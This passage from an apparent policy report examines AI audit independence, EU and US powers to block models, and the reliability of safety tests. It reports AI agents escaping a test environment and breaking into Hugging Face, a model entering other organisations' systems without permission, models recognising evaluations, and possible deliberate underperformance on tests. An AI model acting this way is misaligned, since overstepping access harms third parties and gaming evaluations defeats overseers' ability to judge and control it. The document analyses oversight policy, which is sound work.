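AI evaluators depend on developers even when they take no money from them. The nonprofit METR has declined payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free use of their models. Adan and colleagues treat such free credits as only partly under an evaluator's control, because the developer can withdraw them. In their study of 12 African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but relied on other people's computers or model access never achieved more than partial independence. This is only a pattern in a small number of cases, and part of it follows from how Adan and colleagues define independence.

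OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms for outsiders who test its models before release. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, and payment never depends on the result. It has given some testers much better access than TÜV had at PIP: early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' written reasoning.

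But OpenAI still chooses the testers and can decide not to invite them back. They sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish their reports. OpenAI says it checks the reports for accuracy and confidential information. Its contracts count anything a tester learns from an unreleased model as confidential, so it could block an embarrassing finding, and testers know this even if it has never done so.

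A better contract would let a developer remove trade secrets and dangerous details within a fixed time, but not change the conclusions. The tester could say publicly how much the developer had removed.

The White House accord has the same weakness as Gujarat's old system, because each company picks its own auditor and the accord doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

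OpenAI asked METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI soon cited it, along with an assessment by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, when replying to questions from Greg Casar, a member of Congress. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because OpenAI hadn't released the logs he had asked for. An outside report can reassure people more if they can also see some of the evidence.

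About a month after METR's report, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

The three gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak reported being told, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", and replied publicly that talking to METR had been part of the job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term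 interests. In a joint letter, they said they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

OpenAI disputes this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

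OpenAI hasn't published details of the violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to punish staff who leak secrets, and it may have good legal reasons not to discuss individual cases. But whichever account is true, the dismissals could affect audits, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an auditor now have more reason to say little, much like the Boeing employees who kept quiet about a worrying simulator test.

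Clear rules would reduce this risk. Before an audit starts, the developer and the auditor could agree in writing which information staff may share, and a law could protect staff who stay within those limits. The company could still dismiss someone who exceeded them, and outsiders could judge the dismissal against the written agreement.

### Which rules the evidence supports

| Rule for AI audits | Main evidence | Strength |
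|---|---|---|
| Combine assigned auditors, central payment, re-checks and pay for accuracy | Gujarat experiment | Strong for factories, untested for AI |
| Don't let developers choose between competing auditors | Vehicle tests, bond ratings, building control | Moderate |
| Re-check a random sample of audits without warning | Gujarat, inspections of accounting firms, PIP | Moderate |
| Pay auditors more for accurate work | Jump in reported pollution in Gujarat's second year | Suggestive |
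| Don't let auditors sell other services to the same client | Arthur Andersen | Weak, one famous case |
| Guarantee the right to publish and to talk to staff | OpenAI's contracts and dismissals, Boeing | Weak, plausible but untested |
| Hire enough testers before the state takes over | English building control | Weak, one case, but hard to dispute |

Developers could still pay for the whole system. The important change in Gujarat was that factories no longer chose their auditors or paid them directly. A government could charge every large developer a levy, put the money in a central fund and assign auditors from a licensed list. Randomly assigned auditors, like government evaluators who rotate between companies, would need time to learn each developer's systems, so assignments might have to last several years.

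Re-checks suit AI in one respect, because a model's developer can save the exact version an auditor tested. A public body such as UK AISI could then repeat a fifth of the tests with far fewer staff than it would need to run them all. The computing can also be cheap, as it was in the Zero Energy test.

Deciding who was right would be harder in AI audits than in Gujarat. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors with the same kind of equipment, so a large gap usually meant somebody had cheated. Two honest AI testers can get different results because one writes better instructions for the model or lets it work longer. An oversight body could reasonably penalise an auditor for reporting a test score nobody can reproduce, but it would have much weaker grounds for penalising one whose judgement about a developer's safeguards turned out to be wrong.

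## Turning a test result into a decision a company must obey

An accurate and honest test report doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network on every attempt, and British law left OpenAI free to keep selling the model. A government that wants to be able to stop such a model needs six things:

- Access: a right to examine the model that the developer can't refuse.
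- A valid test: one that measures the danger the government is worried about.
- A threshold: a result, fixed before the test, that triggers action.
- A decision-maker: a named official or body that has to act on the result.
- A sanction: a penalty big enough to make obeying the cheaper choice.
- An appeal: a way for the developer to show that the test or the decision was wrong.

No government has all six yet.

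| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | US federal government | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary on paper | The state runs no tests |
| Threshold | None | Broad legal wording | Unpublished | The developer's own framework |
| Who decides | The developer | European Commission | Commerce Department, in June 2026 | Attorney general, through the courts |
| Sanction | None | Fines, restriction or recall | Export controls | Up to $3 million per violation |
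| Appeal | Not needed | EU Court of Justice | Narrow | State courts |

UK AISI's lack of power may help it get access to models. Developers have little reason to withhold a model or dispute a test if the result can't block a sale. If a bad result could cost a company a billion pounds, its lawyers would question the method in detail, and the institute would have to spend much more time defending its work.

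### The EU's powers since August 2026

The European Union has the most complete set of legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission's online edition of the Act describes how enforcement works.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a company is complying. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk (a danger of large-scale harm), for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and demand access to the model, including its source code. The law firm CMS noted that a draft of the detailed rules also covered the model's weights and the computers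 that host it.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a company to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". If a company offers to fix the problem itself, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case.

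The Act calls these demands "requests", but *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company that ignores them or refuses to provide information or access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum of €600 million. If its model would earn €1 billion before it was replaced, the developer might do better to pay the fine than to withdraw the model, although it would also risk another fine and lost customers.

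Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the procedural rules, which also give companies access to the Commission's file.

The weakest part of the EU's system is its threshold for a recall. The Act doesn't specify which test result would lead to one, so the Commission could treat similar results differently. A recall also can't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot.

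### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, reports that the Commission used the requests to ask developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of those models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

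On September 11, a Commission spokesman told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could go further and recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By October the AI Office was investigating two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. The two developers had volunteered some documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

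In November the Commission asked the two American companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

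It is too early to call the AI Office timid. The European Commission had said in advance, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, that it would rely on technical discussions with companies first and use its formal powers if those failed. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to examine some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Under the Commission's new powers, Anthropic now risks a fine if it refuses access.

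The European Commission's record with online platforms suggests that penalties will be slow. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. If AI cases take that long, the Commission will penalise companies for models they have already replaced several times.

The two incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, this exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The exemption seems less likely to cover a model that customers can already use, and one of the two OpenAI models involved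 was Sol, the company's flagship. But the EU may have no power over a model before its release, when the developer knows least about what it will do.

### The June order against Anthropic

The US government used a law that Congress had written for a different purpose to stop two AI models. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, which normally keeps sensitive technology from leaving the country, but it also applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

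Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* gives the government's reasons, relying partly on an unnamed official quoted by Axios. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Officials apparently feared that a newly reported jailbreak would let anyone use Fable's hacking capabilities. They wanted the models offline until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which the official thought could happen within a few weeks.

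On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who those partners were. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. Anthropic's models returned on July 1. A week later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

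The order lasted 19 days, which fits the official's description of it as a temporary measure to gain time. The government could also argue that it had no better tool, because Congress hadn't passed a law for stopping a dangerous model.

### Why critics call it licensing

Two think tanks that often disagree about regulation both concluded that the June events amount to licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, argues that the president now controls what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements.

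Trump's executive order on AI testing rules out compulsory licensing, and a developer may still legally release a model without asking the government. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market after that competitor refused a request. A company would have to be very confident to refuse the next request, so those who call the arrangement "licensing" are describing its effect fairly.

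Transformer accepts that governments may need the power to block dangerous models, as Anthropic had argued, but objects that the order was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were worried about safety or punishing the company. A published threshold would have made it easier to tell, because anyone could have asked whether Fable exceeded it and whether GPT-5.6 did too.

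Export controls also leave a company with few ways to appeal. The 2018 law behind them exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. A developer could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In a precedent from the 1990s, a federal district court agreed with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that an encryption program's source code was a form of speech, which the government couldn't freely restrict through export licences. The case never reached the Supreme Court.

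A proper licensing law would probably survive a free-speech challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the Constitution's free-speech protection likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would likely allow a government approval process in either case. They think the president would need a new law from Congress to create one. They worry more about speed, because American agencies must follow procedures that can take much longer than developing a new model.

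Approval for public release also does not address dangers inside the laboratory. Two weeks after the reported approval of GPT-5.6, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

### Who could block a model under the new proposals

Several proposals in Congress would give the government a clearer power to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | What they would have to show |
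|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | An emergency involving a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act links the test to the decision most directly, because its verification organisations must refer such a risk to the secretary. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could supply the evidence. A report from the monitors proposed in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act couldn't stop a release by itself. An official or a court would have to act on it.

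The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with the practical problem that a developer may be unable to carry out an order to stop a model. The Next Web reports that developers of models costing at least $100 million to train would have to keep the technical ability to slow those models down or shut them off.

Politico published Anthropic's draft in October 2026, and safety advocates criticised it as weaker than the main bill before Congress. After what happened in June, the company has an interest in making the government go to court first. It also has a good argument, since a judge, whom the president can't dismiss, is less likely than a cabinet secretary to block a model because its developer has quarrelled with the president. Going to court needn't be slow, because an American federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours if the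 danger is urgent enough.

Proof is a bigger problem than speed. A test can show that a model can attack a hospital's network, but not that someone is about to use it that way. If a court took "imminent" literally, the government might have to wait until an attack was under way. The FRONTIER Act uses similar words, but the commerce secretary would apply them first and could act on weaker evidence than a judge might demand.

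Suppose 1 in 100 new models is unsafe, and a test fails 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. A model that fails then has only a 15% chance of being unsafe, so a judge who asked whether it was more likely than not to be unsafe would have to let it go on sale. Most people wouldn't board an aircraft with a 15% chance of being unsafe. A law should therefore say how large a risk the government has to prove, instead of leaving judges to decide whether they need proof of the harm itself.

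The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, the model stays on the market, but if a licensing law makes the developer prove that it is safe, the model stays off. Poor testing therefore favours the developer when the government has the burden of proof, and could block nearly every model when the developer has it.

The Center for American Progress proposes a compromise in which the president could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the decision, defend it in court and accept that Congress might overrule it. A time limit would reduce the harm from a mistaken restriction and give testers a chance to gather better evidence.

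### How a weak test weakens the law

A developer facing a block has a strong incentive to challenge the test, and current tests are easy to challenge. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can suspect this and still behave normally, but if the suspicion makes it behave better, passing the test is weak evidence of how it will treat real users.

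A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make a failed result less convincing. A developer could argue that its model attacked a simulated network only because it had worked out that the network was fake. This argument is much weaker when the test measures what the model can do, because a model that breaks into a realistic network has the skill, whatever it believed at the time. Tests of dangerous abilities are therefore a better basis for blocking a model than tests of its intentions, although a model that suspects a test could hide an ability by doing badly on purpose.

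Results also depend on how much computing power the testers pay for, so UK AISI advises always reading a model's cyber risk alongside the test's budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

A legal threshold for what a model can do has to include a budget for attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network each time it tries. A tester who can afford 10 attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one success, while a criminal who can afford 60 has about a 95% chance. If the law banned any model "able to break into the network", the company and the regulator could each make a reasonable case about whether the ban applied. The threshold could instead be one success in 60 attempts at a stated cost per attempt, which the regulator would have to lower as computing gets cheaper.

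### What a second test can repair

A second body can catch many mistakes, but the law has to specify what happens when the two disagree. In this example, 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and the error rates are the same as before. We assume for now that the two bodies err independently.

| Rule | Unsafe models allowed | Safe models blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test decides | 10 | 45 | 33% |
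| Block only if both tests fail the model | 19 | 2 | 3% |
| Block if either test fails the model | 1 | 88 | 47% |

Blocking a model only if it fails two tests almost eliminates wrong blocks, but lets through nearly twice as many unsafe models as a single test would. Blocking it if it fails either test does the reverse. A government could use both rules at different stages, delaying a release for a few weeks after one fail and blocking it for longer only after a second. Some safe models would be delayed, but few would be kept off the market for longer. Unsafe models that passed the second test would still go on sale after the delay, so when the testers disagree, the model should get a third, more thorough examination.

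It is hard to make two tests independent. If 30 of the 100 unsafe models recognise any safety test and behave well in it, one test misses 37 unsafe models, and adding a second only reduces this to about 31, because both tests miss the same 30. The second body would help more if it used a different method, such as examining the model's internal workings or the records of how the company's own staff use it. Two bodies that both run UK AISI's free software may miss the same problems.

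### What published methods and appeals can repair

Publishing the method lets a developer check a result before arguing about it. The tester can state in advance the number of attempts, the budget, the scoring and the result that would trigger action. It has to keep the exact tasks secret from developers, but it can share the tasks with a second body under confidentiality rules. If that body gets a very different result from the same version of the model, the regulator should find out why before blocking anything. A developer that can't find a flaw in the method or get a better result with it will have a hard time persuading a judge.

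Published thresholds would also restrain officials. The commerce secretary couldn't easily block one company's model and clear a competitor's if both had scored the same. However, a fixed threshold won't cover dangers nobody foresaw when setting it, so the regulator still needs some discretion. It could publicly explain each departure from the threshold.

An appeal has to be quick to be useful, because a blocked model soon becomes obsolete. The law could let the developer demand a new test, run within days by people who had no part in the first one. A court could hear the legal argument afterwards.

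Appeals mostly correct decisions that wrongly block a model, because a developer whose unsafe model has passed won't complain. The people it might harm usually don't know about the test, and they may have no right to challenge the result. The EU has some partial substitutes. Its scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt an evaluation, held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who knows that a model behaved differently in the company's own tests could use the whistleblower channel to get a wrong pass reviewed.
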